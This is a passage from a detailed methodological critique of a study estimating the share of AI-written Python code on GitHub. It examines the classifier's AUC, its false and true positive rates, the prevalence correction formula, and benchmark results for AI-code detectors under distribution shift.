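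"Average Rate of True positives" is not a standard term. It may be another name for average precision, because it replaces the preprint's "Average Precision" in the same sentence, and the authors cite the manual page on precision and recall for scikit-learn, a widely used software library. But its value can't be the June figure rounded, because 0.9685 would round to 0.97. If the authors meant average precision, they must have repeated the test and got a slightly different result.

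The words could also refer to the TPR, since that is the rate of true positives. The classifier would then catch 95% of AI-generated functions. That figure alone wouldn't show that the classifier is accurate, because a low cut-off makes a high TPR easy to get but also raises the FPR.

### What an AUC of 0.964 leaves open

Calculating error rates from an AUC requires an assumption about how the scores are distributed. A common assumption is that the scores of both groups follow bell curves of equal width, with the AI curve centered on a higher score. Actual scores usually don't follow this pattern, since classifiers of this type tend to give many scores near 0% or 100%. This doesn't matter much, because stretching the scale without changing the order of the scores leaves the AUC the same.

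For an AUC of 0.964, the centres of the two curves have to be about 2.55 standard deviations apart. If the cut-off is halfway between them, the TPR is about 90% and the FPR about 10%. This is an illustration, not a finding of the study. Other cut-offs on the same two curves give these combinations:

| FPR | TPR |
|---|---|
| 1% | 59% |
| 5% | 82% |
| 10% | 90% |
| 18% | 95% |

If the 0.95 in the *Science* article is the TPR, on this assumption the classifier would label nearly a fifth of human-written functions as AI-generated. The authors do not state their cut-off in the preprint. A cut-off of 50% would be the usual choice, but it might not lie exactly halfway between the curves.

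The curves may also have different shapes. One classifier might give 93% of AI functions a higher score than any human function, but be unable to tell the other 7% from human code. Its AUC would be about 0.965, and with the right cut-off it would have a TPR of 93% and an FPR of zero. Another might give 93% of human functions a lower score than any AI function, but be unable to tell the other 7% from AI code. Its AUC would be the same, but it could have a TPR of 100% and an FPR of 7%.

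Among 1,000 GitHub functions of which an LLM wrote 50, the first classifier would label about 47 as AI-generated and the second about 117. The researchers can correct for either classifier's errors if they know both rates, but they can't work out those rates from the AUC alone.

The authors reported an average precision of 0.9685, which fits the bell-curve illustration fairly well. Two equal bell curves with this AUC would give about 0.965 if half of the test functions were AI-generated. So 90% and 10% are reasonable working values, though the true ones could easily differ by several points.

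### Why the same classifier looks worse on GitHub

Like the scores, the AI labels are less trustworthy when AI-generated code is rare. The table applies the illustrative rates of 90% and 10% to 1,000 functions:

| | Real AI share 29% | Real AI share 5% |
|---|---|---|
| AI-generated functions | 290 | 50 |
| AI-generated and labelled AI | 261 | 45 |
| Human-written functions | 710 | 950 |
| Human-written but labelled AI | 71 | 95 |
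| All functions labelled AI | 332 | 140 |
| Share of AI labels that are right | 79% | 32% |

About four out of five AI labels would be right at the US share of AI-generated code for the end of 2024, but only one out of three would be right at the 2022 share of about 5%.

Average precision also depends on the share of functions that are AI-generated. Under the bell-curve assumption, it would fall from about 0.97 in a test set where half the functions are AI-generated to about 0.74 if only 5% were. The reported 0.9685 therefore applies to the test set, not to GitHub.

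The classifier's mistakes matter more for individual developers than for national totals, which the authors correct for expected errors. To link AI use to productivity, they need a value for each developer, which they calculate in the preprint from only eight functions at a time. If the false positive rate is 10% and errors are independent, a developer who never uses AI has a 57% chance of having at least one of eight functions labeled as AI-generated.

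The authors were aware of this noise. When they averaged over more functions per developer, the estimated effect of AI on output grew, as expected if errors in the individual values had been hiding part of it. They concluded that their productivity estimates are probably too low. This applies to the 3.6% increase in contributions, not to the 29% figure.

### How independent the test was

Daniotti and colleagues described their scores as "out-of-sample", meaning that the functions used for testing were not in the classifier's training data. There are two reasons to think the test and training data were not completely separate.

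The reported scores seem to come from the same evaluation set that the researchers used to pick the best of the ten training epochs, since the preprint describes no other test set. A version can score best partly by luck, which makes its reported score too high. Researchers usually avoid this by testing the chosen version on a third set that played no part in the choice.

The effect should be small here. If the ground truth data held about 8,000 functions, the evaluation set had about 1,600, and chance would typically move the AUC by about 0.005 in either direction. Picking the best of ten unrelated versions of equal quality would then raise the AUC by about 0.007 on average, purely by luck. Ten stages of one training run make many of the same mistakes, so the real increase is probably smaller.

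The size of the set also limits how precisely the authors could measure the error rates. With about 800 human functions in the test, an FPR of 10% has a margin of error of about two percentage points.

The second reason is the random split. In the preprint, the authors mention a fixed random seed, which lets others repeat the split, but they don't mention keeping each AI function together with its human original. If they split the functions one by one, about 80% of the AI functions in the test had their human original in the training data.

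Training on one function of a pair and testing on the other could make the test too easy, but it could also make it harder, because the two functions have opposite labels. If the classifier has memorised that a certain function for averaging positive numbers is human-written, it is more likely to mislabel the LLM's version as human-written too.

Overlaps between functions with the same label are more of a concern. Programmers copy code between projects, so a random sample from GitHub can include near-identical functions, and one may end up in the training set and the other in the test set. Two functions by the same developer may also reflect that person's habits, which the classifier can recognise without learning anything general about human code. On the AI side, the researchers may have had more than one LLM write a function from the same description. Those functions could be very similar,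 and the classifier could then label one correctly in the test because it had trained on another.

The researchers could have avoided most of this by keeping all functions from one project, together with their AI counterparts, on the same side of the split. They don't say in the preprint whether they did. If they didn't, the AUC of 0.964 is probably a little too high, but it's unclear by how much.

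The larger problem is that the test functions come from the same narrow sources as the training functions. Even with a perfect split between the two sets, a high score would show only that the classifier works on similar functions.

### A check on code from before Copilot

Functions that developers committed before GitHub released a preview of Copilot in June 2021 provide some evidence from outside the ground truth data. Practically all of them were human-written, so any that the classifier labelled AI were false positives.

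In the preprint, Daniotti and colleagues put the AI share in the United States at 0% in 2020, after subtracting the false positives they expected from the test. The classifier therefore flagged about as many real GitHub functions from that year as the test had led them to expect. This is encouraging because the false positive rate was about the same on millions of lines of ordinary code that the researchers hadn't selected for training and that was two years newer than most of their human examples.

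The check doesn't work from 2021 on, when it would be most useful, because a rise in the false positive rate would look the same as a rise in AI use. If human coding style changed mostly after 2020, the check would have missed it.

The authors also tested whether the classifier was more likely to mistake developers' code for AI output in busy periods. That could make AI use look linked to productivity when it isn't. In data from before 2022, they found no statistically significant relation between a developer's detected AI share and the number of commits or new libraries (packages of ready-made code) in the same quarter. The lowest p-value they reported was 0.05, which is borderline. Some developers will have used the Copilot preview in late 2021, but probably too few to affect the result.

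### Newer models

The *Science* article adds two tests that were not in the June preprint. One uses code from LLMs released after data collection ended, and the other uses code from real conversations with ChatGPT. The details are in section S2 of the supplement. In the main text, the authors gave no numbers and wrote only that the classifier "correctly identifies" such code, "albeit with somewhat lower accuracy". The lower accuracy could apply to both tests or only to the one using conversations.

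The file names in *Data from* show which newer models the researchers used: Claude Sonnet 4 from Anthropic, DeepSeek-V3 from DeepSeek, and GPT-4.1 and o3 from OpenAI. Including Claude and DeepSeek partly answers the objection that the only LLMs represented in the training data are OpenAI's. If the classifier can recognise code from Claude and DeepSeek, it must have learned something that code from different companies' LLMs has in common.

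These models are an imperfect test of the 29% figure, however, because they could have written almost none of the code in the study. DeepSeek-V3 came out in the last week of December 2024 and the other three in spring 2025. Programmers in 2024 were using models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and neither appears in the file names. Claude Sonnet 4 is a fair substitute for Claude 3.5 Sonnet because it is a later model in the same series, but LLMs from the same company can differ in how much they comment and how they lay out code.

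The authors added that retraining the classifier on code from the newer models "further improves performance". The original version therefore missed some of those models' code that a classifier of the same design could have caught. Its TPR on code from 2025 or later is likely to be lower than in the main test.

### Real conversations with ChatGPT

The conversations come from WildChat, a public collection of exchanges between ChatGPT and its users that begins in April 2023. According to *WildCode Revisited* (2025), 82,843 of its 837,989 conversations, or about one in ten, contain code from ChatGPT. About three quarters of those used versions of GPT-3.5, and the rest used versions of GPT-4. A larger release contains 3.2 million conversations, 587,568 of them with code, according to *Developer-LLM Conversations*. The *Science* article cites the paper on the earlier release.

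This test addresses the study's reliance on a single pair of prompts, because people on WildChat asked for code in their own words, often over several messages. The test files came from GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4, two of the three models used to generate the training data, so the main difference was how people asked. If the classifier did worse here, its accuracy depends on the prompt as well as the model.

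Some of the classifier's apparent errors may come from how the test labels code. People often paste their own code into ChatGPT and ask it to fix an error, and ChatGPT returns the whole function with one line changed. The test would label this function AI-generated because it comes from ChatGPT's reply, although a person wrote most of it. If the classifier labeled it human-written, that would count as an error even though it is arguably correct.

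The newer-model test used new models, probably with prompts much like the original ones, while the WildChat test used new prompts with familiar models. Code that a developer in late 2024 got by chatting with Claude and then edited differs from the training data in the model, the prompts and the editing, so the classifier could be less accurate on it than in either test.

Judging by the file names, both tests also cover only LLM-generated code, so they can measure the true positive rate in new conditions but not the false positive rate. They can therefore reveal errors that would make the 29% estimate too low, but not errors that would make it too high.

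### Files for working out the error rates

The missing rates can be recovered, at least in principle. The authors put their replication data on Dryad, a public archive for research data, and the description there lists several files with the classifier's results:

| File or folder | Contents | What it could provide |
|---|---|---|
| `pyfunctions_ai_classified.parquet` | Code, true label and prediction for each labelled function | TPR and FPR |
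| `hist_data.npz` | Number of functions in each range of scores | Approximate TPR and FPR at different cut-offs |
| `newmodels_data` | Scores for Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4.1 and o3 | TPR for each newer model |
| `wild_data` | Scores for GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 code from WildChat | TPR on real conversations |

The first file is the most useful because anyone can calculate both rates by comparing its true labels with the predictions. It also includes the code, so one could search it for near-duplicates or run another detector on the same functions.

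It is unclear from the description whether the file contains only the 20% of functions used in the test or all the ground truth data. This is worth checking first, because a classifier usually does better on functions it has trained on, so rates from the whole set would look too good. The number of rows should strongly indicate which it is, since the whole set is five times as large as the test set.

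The other files also need some interpretation. Those for the newer models have 988 or 997 in their names, which might be the number of functions tested, and those for WildChat have "assist" or "synth". The second pair may separate ChatGPT's replies from code that the researchers generated for comparison, but the description has no explanation of either pair. The score ranges in `hist_data.npz` are easier to use, because they would show whether the two groups resemble equal bell curves, and so whether 90% and 10% are good guesses.

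## How similar detectors do on unfamiliar code

The independent studies in this section tested detectors similar in design to the Complexity Science Hub classifier, but none tested that classifier itself. Several of the detectors were built on CodeBERT, the predecessor of GraphCodeBERT. The results show which changes in the code cause errors and in which direction, but they can't be used to determine the error rates of the classifier that produced the 29% figure.

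A distribution shift is a difference between the code a detector was trained on and the code it has to label. Four kinds could affect the study: code from a model that was not in the training data, a different kind of program, code that a person and an LLM wrote together, and AI-generated code that someone has altered to look human-written.

### Five recent studies

Daniil Orel of MBZUAI is the first author of three of the main studies: *CoDet-M4* (Orel, Azizov and Nakov, 2025), *Droid* (Orel, Paul and colleagues, 2025) and *AICD Bench* (Orel, Azizov and colleagues, 2026). *AICD Bench* reuses much of *Droid*'s data, so the two are not fully independent. The other two main studies are *CodeMirage* (Guo, Cheng and colleagues, 2025), from Purdue University, and *Hiding in Plain Sight*, by Pordanesh, Bukhari and colleagues at the University of Calgary.

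All five papers report F1 scores. For AI-generated code, F1 combines precision with the true positive rate (recall), and a perfect detector scores 1. Some of the reported scores average the F1 for AI code with the F1 for human code, so the rows below are not directly comparable.

| Study | Languages | Models that wrote the AI code | Detectors | F1 on familiar code | F1 on unfamiliar code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
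| *AICD Bench* | 9, including Python | 77 | 16 | 0.63 (average) | 0.20 (average, new kind of code) |
| *Droid* | 7, including Python | 43 | 5 existing, several new | 0.99 (new detector) | 0.76 on research code, 0.54 on contest code |
| *CoDet-M4* | Python, Java, C++ | 5 | 6 | 0.96 (CodeBERT) | 0.43 (CodeBERT, new kind of code) |
| *CodeMirage* | 10, including Python | 10 | 10 | Charts only | About 0.65 to 0.70 (average, new model and reworded code) |
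| *Hiding in Plain Sight* | Python | GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 | 0.89 to 0.97 (GPTSniffer) | 0.67 (GPTSniffer, new kind of code) |

### Code from a new model

Pordanesh and colleagues retrained GPTSniffer on Python from two LLMs at a time and tested it on code from a third. It caught 92% of Gemini's code, 73% of GPT-4o's and 66% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's. In tests on functions from GitHub, it had caught 94% to 98% of a model's code when the training data included code from that model. The detector missed more code from unfamiliar models but still rarely mistook human code for AI code, with precision at 0.91 or higher.

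The Claude figure is the most relevant to the 29% estimate, because the Complexity Science Hub team trained its classifier only on code from OpenAI's models. If the classifier did similarly worse on GitHub, the estimate would be too low. In the team's own tests, retraining on newer models improved the classifier, which also suggests that 29% may be an underestimate.

In *CoDet-M4*, Orel and colleagues tested their detectors on 126 programs from seven LLMs and coding tools, including GPT-3.5 and GitHub Copilot. CodeBERT identified only half of the programs as AI-generated, while UniXcoder, a similar model also trained on code, identified 87%. The sample is small and contains no human code, but the gap suggests that one detector's results are a poor guide to another's, even when both do well on familiar code. In *CodeMirage*, fine-tuned detectors such as GPTSniffer scored highest overall, but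 their scores fell more than those of other types when the generating model changed. The authors attribute this to overfitting, which means learning the peculiarities of the training examples.

It is less clear that newer models are harder to detect in general. In the current version of their study, Rahman and colleagues compared four LLMs on 14,485 Python functions from GitHub projects. They trained a separate detector for each LLM, using 18 measures such as the ratio of comments to code. The detector for GPT-3.5 reached an AUC of 0.96 on functions. The detectors for Claude 3 Haiku, Claude Haiku 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS reached about 0.68 to 0.83 across functions and classes, and functions were harder to detect than classes.

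GPT-3.5 is the oldest of the four models, but age doesn't explain the rest of the pattern. Claude 3 Haiku, released in early 2024, is in the harder-to-detect group with a model released a year and a half later. GPT-3.5 seems to have had an unusually recognisable style. The Complexity Science Hub team used it both to generate training data and in the test on real conversations, so their results may look better than they would have with other models.

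A detector that uses the full text can do much better than one that uses 18 measures. GPTSniffer reached an AUC of 0.99 on Claude 3.5 Sonnet's functions after training on that model's code. The newer models' code therefore still differs from human code, and much of the difficulty in detecting it comes from using detectors that weren't trained on it.

The wording of the request seems to matter less. Pordanesh and colleagues tried five further prompt templates on 100 programming tasks, and GPTSniffer's F1 stayed at about 0.96. This is mildly reassuring, since the Complexity Science Hub team relied on a single pair of prompts. But Pordanesh and colleagues apparently trained and tested the detector on the same template each time, so their experiment doesn't show that a detector trained on one style of request can recognise code from another.

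### A new kind of code

Detectors do much worse on a different kind of program from the ones they were trained on. Pordanesh and colleagues trained GPTSniffer on GitHub functions and tested it on solutions to programming exercises. The AI code in both sets came from the same three LLMs. GPTSniffer's recall was 0.99 and its precision was 0.50. A detector that labels everything as AI would get almost the same scores on a test with equal numbers of human and AI samples. Training on exercises and testing on GitHub functions gave nearly the same result.

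*AICD Bench* shows the same failure on a larger scale. It trained detectors on solutions to algorithmic problems in Python, Java and C++, then tested them on research code and general-purpose software in the same languages. The average F1 fell from 0.63 to 0.20. Changing only the programming language lowered it less, to 0.42, and changing both lowered it to 0.21, about the same as changing only the kind of code.

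An F1 of 0.20 is worse than guessing, which scored about 0.46 over the whole test. The scores for guessing imply that 78% of the test samples had one label and 22% the other. Six of the 16 detectors scored exactly what they would have if they had given every sample the rarer label. That label must have been "AI", because Orel and colleagues found that every detector got certain human samples wrong, but found no AI samples that all of them got wrong. CodeBERT scored 0.29 overall, so if it identified all the AI code, it must have labelled roughly nine in ten human samples as AI.

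These shifts are extreme. The shift is milder for the Complexity Science Hub classifier, because its human training examples are mostly a random sample of GitHub functions and the authors applied it to GitHub functions. The random sample should include web software, research scripts and homework in roughly their real proportions, at least for 2018. A detector from *Droid* shows why this helps. Trained only on general-purpose code, mostly from GitHub, it scored 0.99 on similar code, 0.76 on research and data-science code and 0.54 on contest solutions. Research and data science are common uses of Python, so a training set without them would have been a serious weakness.

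Detectors also do worse on smaller pieces of code. *CoDet-M4* trained detectors on functions, classes and full solutions, then tested them on beginners' exercises and short blocks cut from GitHub files. CodeBERT's F1 fell from 0.96 to 0.43. UniXcoder scored 0.63 on the GitHub blocks and 0.44 on the exercises. The Complexity Science Hub team avoided part of this problem by classifying only functions, although many functions are only a few lines long.

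The main remaining difference is the age of the human examples. *Agent or Human?* (Horikawa, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on how human code has changed. It compares about 2.5 million commits from 2020 and 2021 with a similar number from late 2023 and 2024, all from the same 1,224 projects and none with a recognised sign of AI. Its measures of code style and vocabulary scored 0.13 or less on a scale where 0 means the projects had no common direction of change and 1 means they all moved the same way. Commit messages changed more, and most of the change in code came after 2024.

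This counts slightly against the worry that human Python drifted far from the training data before the end of the study period. But the measures are coarse, such as the number of names and the variation in indentation. They hardly changed in 2023 and 2024, when many commits probably contained undisclosed AI code, so they could also miss drift in human code.

### Code that people and LLMs write together

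Programmers often have to change the code an LLM gives them. In a small check, Pordanesh and colleagues ran each of their three LLMs' solutions to 25 exercises, and the best LLM, GPT-4o, solved only 13. Someone who wanted to use GPT-4o's other 12 solutions would have had to fix them, and the resulting code would be partly human-written.

In *CoDet-M4*, Orel and colleagues tested how a detector with only two labels handles such code by asking LLMs to fill gaps in human programs or rewrite them. UniXcoder labelled about 65% of the results as AI, and did so less often as the share of human code rose. The researchers call this a complete failure because they counted every mixed sample as AI-generated. The result is more sensible for measuring "substantial AI support", since programs with less AI-written code should get the label less often.

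Detection also depends on how the person and the LLM worked together. *AICD Bench* includes a test with separate labels for human, AI, mixed and disguised code. The best detector, built on the general language model ModernBERT, labelled 58% of mixed samples as fully AI-generated, 39% as mixed and only 2% as human. Most of its mistakes were on programs that an LLM had completely rewritten. A complete rewrite apparently replaces most of the person's style, while filling a gap leaves it in place. If so, the 29% includes many functions that developers wrote and an LLM then tidied up, but leaves out many in which Copilot completed a few lines.

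Training on mixed code helps. When *CoDet-M4* added a third label and 30,000 mixed examples, CodeBERT and UniXcoder both reached an F1 of about 0.86. Most of UniXcoder's remaining errors were confusions between mixed and fully AI-generated code. A detector like this could have split the 29% into more informative figures for mixed and fully AI-generated code.

Horikawa and colleagues come closest to testing detectors on everyday work. They collected 7.8 million commits from 1,226 GitHub projects, removed the signatures of five AI coding agents (tools such as Claude Code that carry out a task and commit the result), and tried to identify the agents' commits. The best detectors reached an AUC of 0.86, but mainly because agents write long commit messages. Given only the changed code, a simple detector based on word counts reached 0.72, and one based on CodeBERT reached 0.59, which is not far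 above chance.

That is far below the 0.96 the Complexity Science Hub team reported, but the tasks differ. Horikawa and colleagues used CodeBERT without adjusting its weights, which usually works less well than fine-tuning. Their commits include small edits in many languages, while the Complexity Science Hub team kept only Python functions that were new or largely rewritten. Some of the commits labelled human must also contain AI code, which makes any detector look worse. Even so, the result shows that much of the difference between human and AI code can disappear outside a test set of matched functions.

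### Code altered to look human

*Droid* includes AI code designed to escape detection. Some came from LLMs told to write like a human, and some from LLMs trained to prefer human-style answers. The original GPTSniffer caught 49% of this code, and GPTZero, a commercial detector, caught 10%. A new detector trained on such examples caught 92%.

*CodeMirage* tested a milder disguise, in which an LLM renames variables, changes the layout and rearranges the logic. For most detectors, this lowered scores less than a change of model did. Deleting comments may lower scores even less. Rahman and colleagues removed all comments from the AI code and retested their eight detectors, four for functions and four for classes. Seven did as well as before or better, but the detector for GPT-OSS classes fell to the level of chance. *CoDet-M4* deleted all comments before training, and CodeBERT still scored 0.95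 on GitHub code.

### The shifts that matter most on GitHub

Deliberate disguise is probably the least important of the four for ordinary commits. Most developers on GitHub have little reason to hide AI use, unlike students, who may want to hide it from a teacher. But some projects reject AI-generated contributions, so disguise must happen occasionally.

Joint authorship is probably the most important shift, because it is so common and the study's training data contain none of it. New models come next, since the Calgary results suggest the classifier could miss a good part of their code. Both shifts mainly cause the classifier to miss AI code, so they would tend to make the 29% estimate too low.

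In the benchmarks, detectors lose the most accuracy on kinds of code they weren't trained on. They mainly make false positives, labeling human code as AI-generated, which would make the study's estimate too high. Training on GitHub functions reduced this risk. The main remaining risk is that human coding style may have changed after 2020.

### The case for trusting an estimate anyway

Some of the poor results come from narrow training data and can be fixed. The original GPTSniffer, trained on Java, scored 0.38 on Python in *Droid*. After Orel and colleagues retrained it on their varied collection, it scored 0.95, and their best detector reached 0.99. These tests show that a CodeBERT-type model can handle code from many models and several kinds of program at once, provided its training data includes examples of each. They don't show how well the detectors would work on code from other sources,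 because the test code came from the same sources as the training data.

Many of the harshest verdicts also concern labels for individual pieces of code. *CodeMirage* calls current detectors impractical because they generally detected less than 30% of AI-generated code when the false positive rate was limited to 1%. A university that wants to accuse a student needs a limit like that, but researchers estimating the share of AI-generated code across millions of functions don't, because they can correct the total for known error rates.

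The Complexity Science Hub study's estimates depend on its classifier's error rates being the same on GitHub as in the test and staying the same over time. Horikawa and colleagues warn that an estimate of AI activity can otherwise rise or fall when the activity has not changed. One of their detectors, trained on data from June 2025 and not updated, had an AUC of 0.83 for Copilot's commits in July 2025, 0.61 in May 2026 and 0.78 in August 2026. The dip coincided with a change in the standard text of Copilot's commit messages, which the Complexity Science Hub classifier doesn't use. Its error rates could still shift for other reasons, such as developers switching from GPT-3.5 to Claude. Averaging over more functions would not remove an error that affects them all in the same direction.

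## How detections become a share, and how errors move it

The classifier labels some functions as AI-generated even in code from before GitHub released Copilot. A raw count of its labels would therefore show AI use in years when there was practically none. The researchers correct the count with a formula that subtracts the false positives they expect and adds the AI-generated functions they expect the classifier to miss.

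### The correction formula

The raw detection rate is the share of functions that the classifier labels as AI. It has two parts: AI-generated functions that the classifier catches, and human-written functions that it gets wrong. Let *s* be the true share of AI-generated functions, so that 1 − *s* is the human share. The law of total probability adds up the different ways something can happen, each weighted by how common it is. Here it gives:

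raw detection rate = TPR × s + FPR × (1 − s)

Collecting the terms with *s* turns this into:

raw detection rate = FPR + s × (TPR − FPR)

Solving for *s* gives the corrected share:

corrected share = (raw detection rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

The raw rate would equal the FPR if GitHub held no AI code, and the TPR if it held only AI code. The corrected share is the raw rate's distance above the FPR, as a fraction of the gap between the FPR and the TPR. With an illustrative TPR of 90% and FPR of 10%, a true share of 29% gives a raw rate of 33.2%. Subtracting the FPR from that raw rate leaves 23.2 percentage points, and dividing by the 80-point gap gives 29% again.

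Epidemiologists use the same formula to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *Calibrating LLM-Based Population Estimates with Human Validation*, from the job-search company Indeed, derives it the same way and gives its usual name, the Rogan–Gladen estimator. Medical statisticians call the TPR "sensitivity" and use "specificity" for the share of healthy people who test negative, which is 1 − FPR.

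As Indeed points out, the correction can raise or lower a raw rate, depending on which kind of error is more common. If the detector catches 90% of AI-generated functions and wrongly flags 10% of human-written ones, the two kinds of error balance when half of all functions are AI-generated. Below half, false positives outnumber missed AI functions because most functions are human-written, so the correction lowers the rate. All the study's country estimates are below half.

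The June 2025 preprint is not entirely clear about what the authors put into the formula. They define the raw rate as the share of functions detected as AI, but they also write that they correct an average of the classifier's probabilities. The formula works just as well with averages if the average scores of AI and human test functions replace the TPR and FPR. Mixing the two versions would cause a small error. Suppose AI functions score 87% on average and human functions 13%. A true share of 29% then gives an average score of 34.5%, and correcting that with a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 10% gives 31%.

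### If the real error rates differ from the test

The formula removes only the errors the researchers expect. If the classifier makes more or fewer errors on GitHub than in the test, the difference stays in the estimate.

The table shows how much this could matter by changing the real error rates while keeping the raw rate fixed, since the researchers observed the raw rate. The two right-hand columns correspond to the US estimates for the end of 2024 (29%) and for 2022 (about 5%), assuming the researchers corrected with rates of 90% and 10%.

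| Real TPR | Real FPR | True share if the raw rate is 33.2% | True share if the raw rate is 14% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 29% | 5% |
| 75% | 10% | 36% | 6% |
| 90% | 15% | 24% | Below zero |
| 90% | 5% | 33% | 11% |
| 75% | 15% | 30% | Below zero |

In the second row, the classifier misses a quarter of AI code, but the researchers correct for only a tenth. They add back too little and report 29% when the true share is 36%. In the third row, the classifier wrongly flags 15% of human functions, but they correct for only 10%. The remaining false positives count as AI code, so they report 29% when the true share is 24%.

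The estimate is more sensitive to errors in the false positive rate (FPR) than to errors in the true positive rate (TPR). At the end of 2024, each percentage point of error in the FPR moves the estimate by about 0.9 points, compared with less than 0.4 points for the TPR. This is because 71% of the functions are human-written and can produce false positives, while only 29% are AI-generated and can be missed.

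The imbalance is much greater for 2022, when almost all functions were human-written. The TPR hardly matters for that year, and an FPR of 14% instead of 10% would account for the entire 5% AI share. Explaining the 29% share the same way would require an FPR of 33%, more than three times the assumed rate. The level of AI use in 2022 is therefore quite uncertain, but it is hard to attribute the large increase since then to false positives alone.

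The last row gives 30%, almost the reported figure, even though both rates are far from accurate. Errors in opposite directions can cancel out, but the method doesn't ensure that they will.

### Why narrow confidence intervals don't settle it

The replication files in *Data from* include a standard error for each country's corrected share in each year. A standard error measures how much an estimate would vary across samples of the same size. With millions of functions, it's bound to be small. If the estimate for late 2024 used 100,000 US functions (an invented number), the 95% margin would be about 0.4 percentage points. The margin would be somewhat larger in practice because functions by the same developer tend to resemble one another.

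This margin doesn't include error from the much smaller test set. If the TPR and FPR each have a margin of roughly two points, together they could move the 29% by about two points in either direction, to between 27% and 31%. Collecting more code from GitHub would not narrow that range, because the uncertainty comes from the test. In the preprint, the authors treat both rates as exact and describe no step that carries the rates' uncertainty into the result.

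The division in the formula also magnifies errors. With rates of 90% and 10%, the divisor is 0.8, so an error of one point in the raw rate becomes 1.25 points in the corrected share. With rates of 60% and 40%, the same error would become five points. In *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026), which compares pull requests (proposed changes to a project) by AI agents and by people, correcting for the instrument's measured error left the researchers unable to confirm or rule out the trends they had first found.

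The Complexity Science Hub estimate is more reliable, because its classifier is more accurate than that and its sample is huge. But even an interval that included the uncertainty from the test would assume that the classifier's error rates are the same on GitHub as in the test. If human coding style has changed, or if developers have switched to models the classifier recognises less well, the true share can lie outside any interval calculated this way.

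### Did the false positive rate stay the same?

The best evidence on false positives is still the corrected US share of 0% in 2020. If the unrounded estimate was within half a percentage point of zero, the actual false positive rate that year was within about 0.4 points of the rate in the test. However, the correction can produce a negative estimate, and the study doesn't state whether it would have been reported as zero.

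The researchers could have used the 2020 code more directly, by taking its raw detection rate as the false positive rate for all later years. The estimates would then not depend on the small set of human test functions, but they would still depend on human coding style staying the same after 2020.

The spread of automatic formatters is one reason it may not have. Another is the probable spread of type hints, optional notes about the kind of value a function expects, as in `price: float`, where `float` means a number with decimals. Python has supported them since 2015, but many projects in 2018 still had to run on older versions that did not. If the GPT models used type hints more often than the 2018 developers did, the classifier may treat them as a sign of AI.

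Programmers may also imitate the AI code they read. The share of Python function names in snake_case (lowercase words joined by underscores) rose from 40.7% in early 2023 to 49.8% in the third quarter of 2025. LLM-written code probably accounts for part of this rise. If people also picked up the habit, the classifier may now flag more of the code they write themselves as AI-generated. The two causes are very hard to separate in GitHub code because nobody knows which functions people wrote.

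The timing of the increase counts against gradual drift as the main explanation. Daniotti and colleagues found that the US share rose sharply after the launches of Copilot, ChatGPT and the second generation of LLMs. Programmers had no reason to suddenly adopt formatters and type hints at those times. They could have started imitating AI code after a launch, but presumably with some delay, since people have to read a good deal of it before it changes how they write.

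China's result gives a rough limit on how much changes in human coding style could have inflated the US share. Formatters and type hints are available everywhere, so they should have raised false positives in both China and the United States. With the illustrative rates, China's 12% share corresponds to a raw rate of 19.6%. If Chinese developers on GitHub had used no AI at all, all of those detections would be false positives, and the FPR would be 19.6%. At that rate, the US share would still be 19%. Some Chinese developers certainly did use AI, so drift common to both countries should have had a smaller effect than this. The argument fails if human style changed much more in the United States than in China.

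### Did the true positive rate stay the same?

The TPR has no equivalent of 2020, because there has never been a period when LLMs wrote all the code on GitHub. The researchers have to estimate the TPR from their test functions, and the tests on unfamiliar code suggest that the real rate is lower.

The size of the effect depends on which models developers used. Early in the period, nearly all AI code probably came from OpenAI's models, which also wrote the training examples. By late 2024, many programmers had switched to Claude. Suppose the classifier catches 90% of the AI code from some models but only 66% from others, the rate at which the retrained GPTSniffer caught code from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. If the second group wrote a third of the AI code, the overall TPR would be 82%, and a raw rate of 33.2% would mean a true share of 32%.

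A falling TPR would also make the curve flatten too early, because the classifier would miss more and more of the new AI code. Drift in human style would make growth look faster than it was. Researchers who extend the series beyond 2024 with the original classifier will face both problems, and retraining it on newer models solves only the first.

### Comparing countries

The ranking of countries depends on the classifier performing equally well in each. The preprint gives one pair of error rates, measured on the whole ground truth set, and none by country.

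LLMs wrote the AI examples from English descriptions, so nearly all of those examples probably have English comments. The human examples from GitHub probably include some with comments in Chinese, Russian or other languages. The classifier could easily have learned that a comment in Chinese means a human author. A developer in Shanghai who prompts an LLM in Chinese may get Chinese comments back, and the classifier would then be more likely to label the function as human-written. Chinese comments would also make false positives rarer in China, which weakens the limit of 19% calculated above.

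The choice of models suggests an error in the same direction. Daniotti and colleagues note that OpenAI and Anthropic block access from China and Russia, although many users get around this. Developers in those countries had more reason to use other companies' models, which are missing from the training data.

If the classifier caught only 65% of AI code by Chinese developers, a raw rate of 19.6% would mean a true share of about 17% instead of 12%. China would still trail the United States, but by 12 points rather than 17. The same reasoning applies to Russia, but less to India, where programmers usually write comments in English and OpenAI's services were available.

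Readers can check some of this with the replication files, which give the corrected share for each country and year, by seeing whether the estimates for 2019 and 2020 are close to zero in all six countries. A share well above zero would mean that the FPR is too low for that country, and a negative share would mean that it is too high. Differences in the TPR would not show up in this check.

### Comparing newcomers and veterans

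The study measures experience in years since a developer's first recorded activity on GitHub. Newcomers have an AI share of 37%, against 27% for veterans, but the classifier might also produce more false positives on newcomers' code. Beginners often write short, self-contained functions with a comment for each step, as they learned from tutorials, and LLMs write much the same way. People who learned Python recently may also have used type hints and formatters from the start, while veterans kept the habits of 2018 that the classifier associates with human authors.

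This difference would have to be large to produce the whole gap, though. If newcomers' true share were also 27%, the classifier would have to flag about 21% of their human-written functions, compared with 10% for veterans.

A chart in the June preprint makes that unlikely. It plots developers' AI shares in 2019, when every AI label was a false positive, against their time on GitHub. With an FPR of 21%, newcomers would have had a corrected share of about 14%, but the chart's vertical axis ends at 8%. A smaller difference in false positives could still explain part of the gap, and the chart can't show whether newcomers in 2023 or 2024 write code differently from newcomers in 2019.

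The replication file of labelled functions allows a more direct test. It also has a column for the developer's experience, so anyone can calculate error rates separately for beginners and veterans.

### A reconstruction of the missing rates

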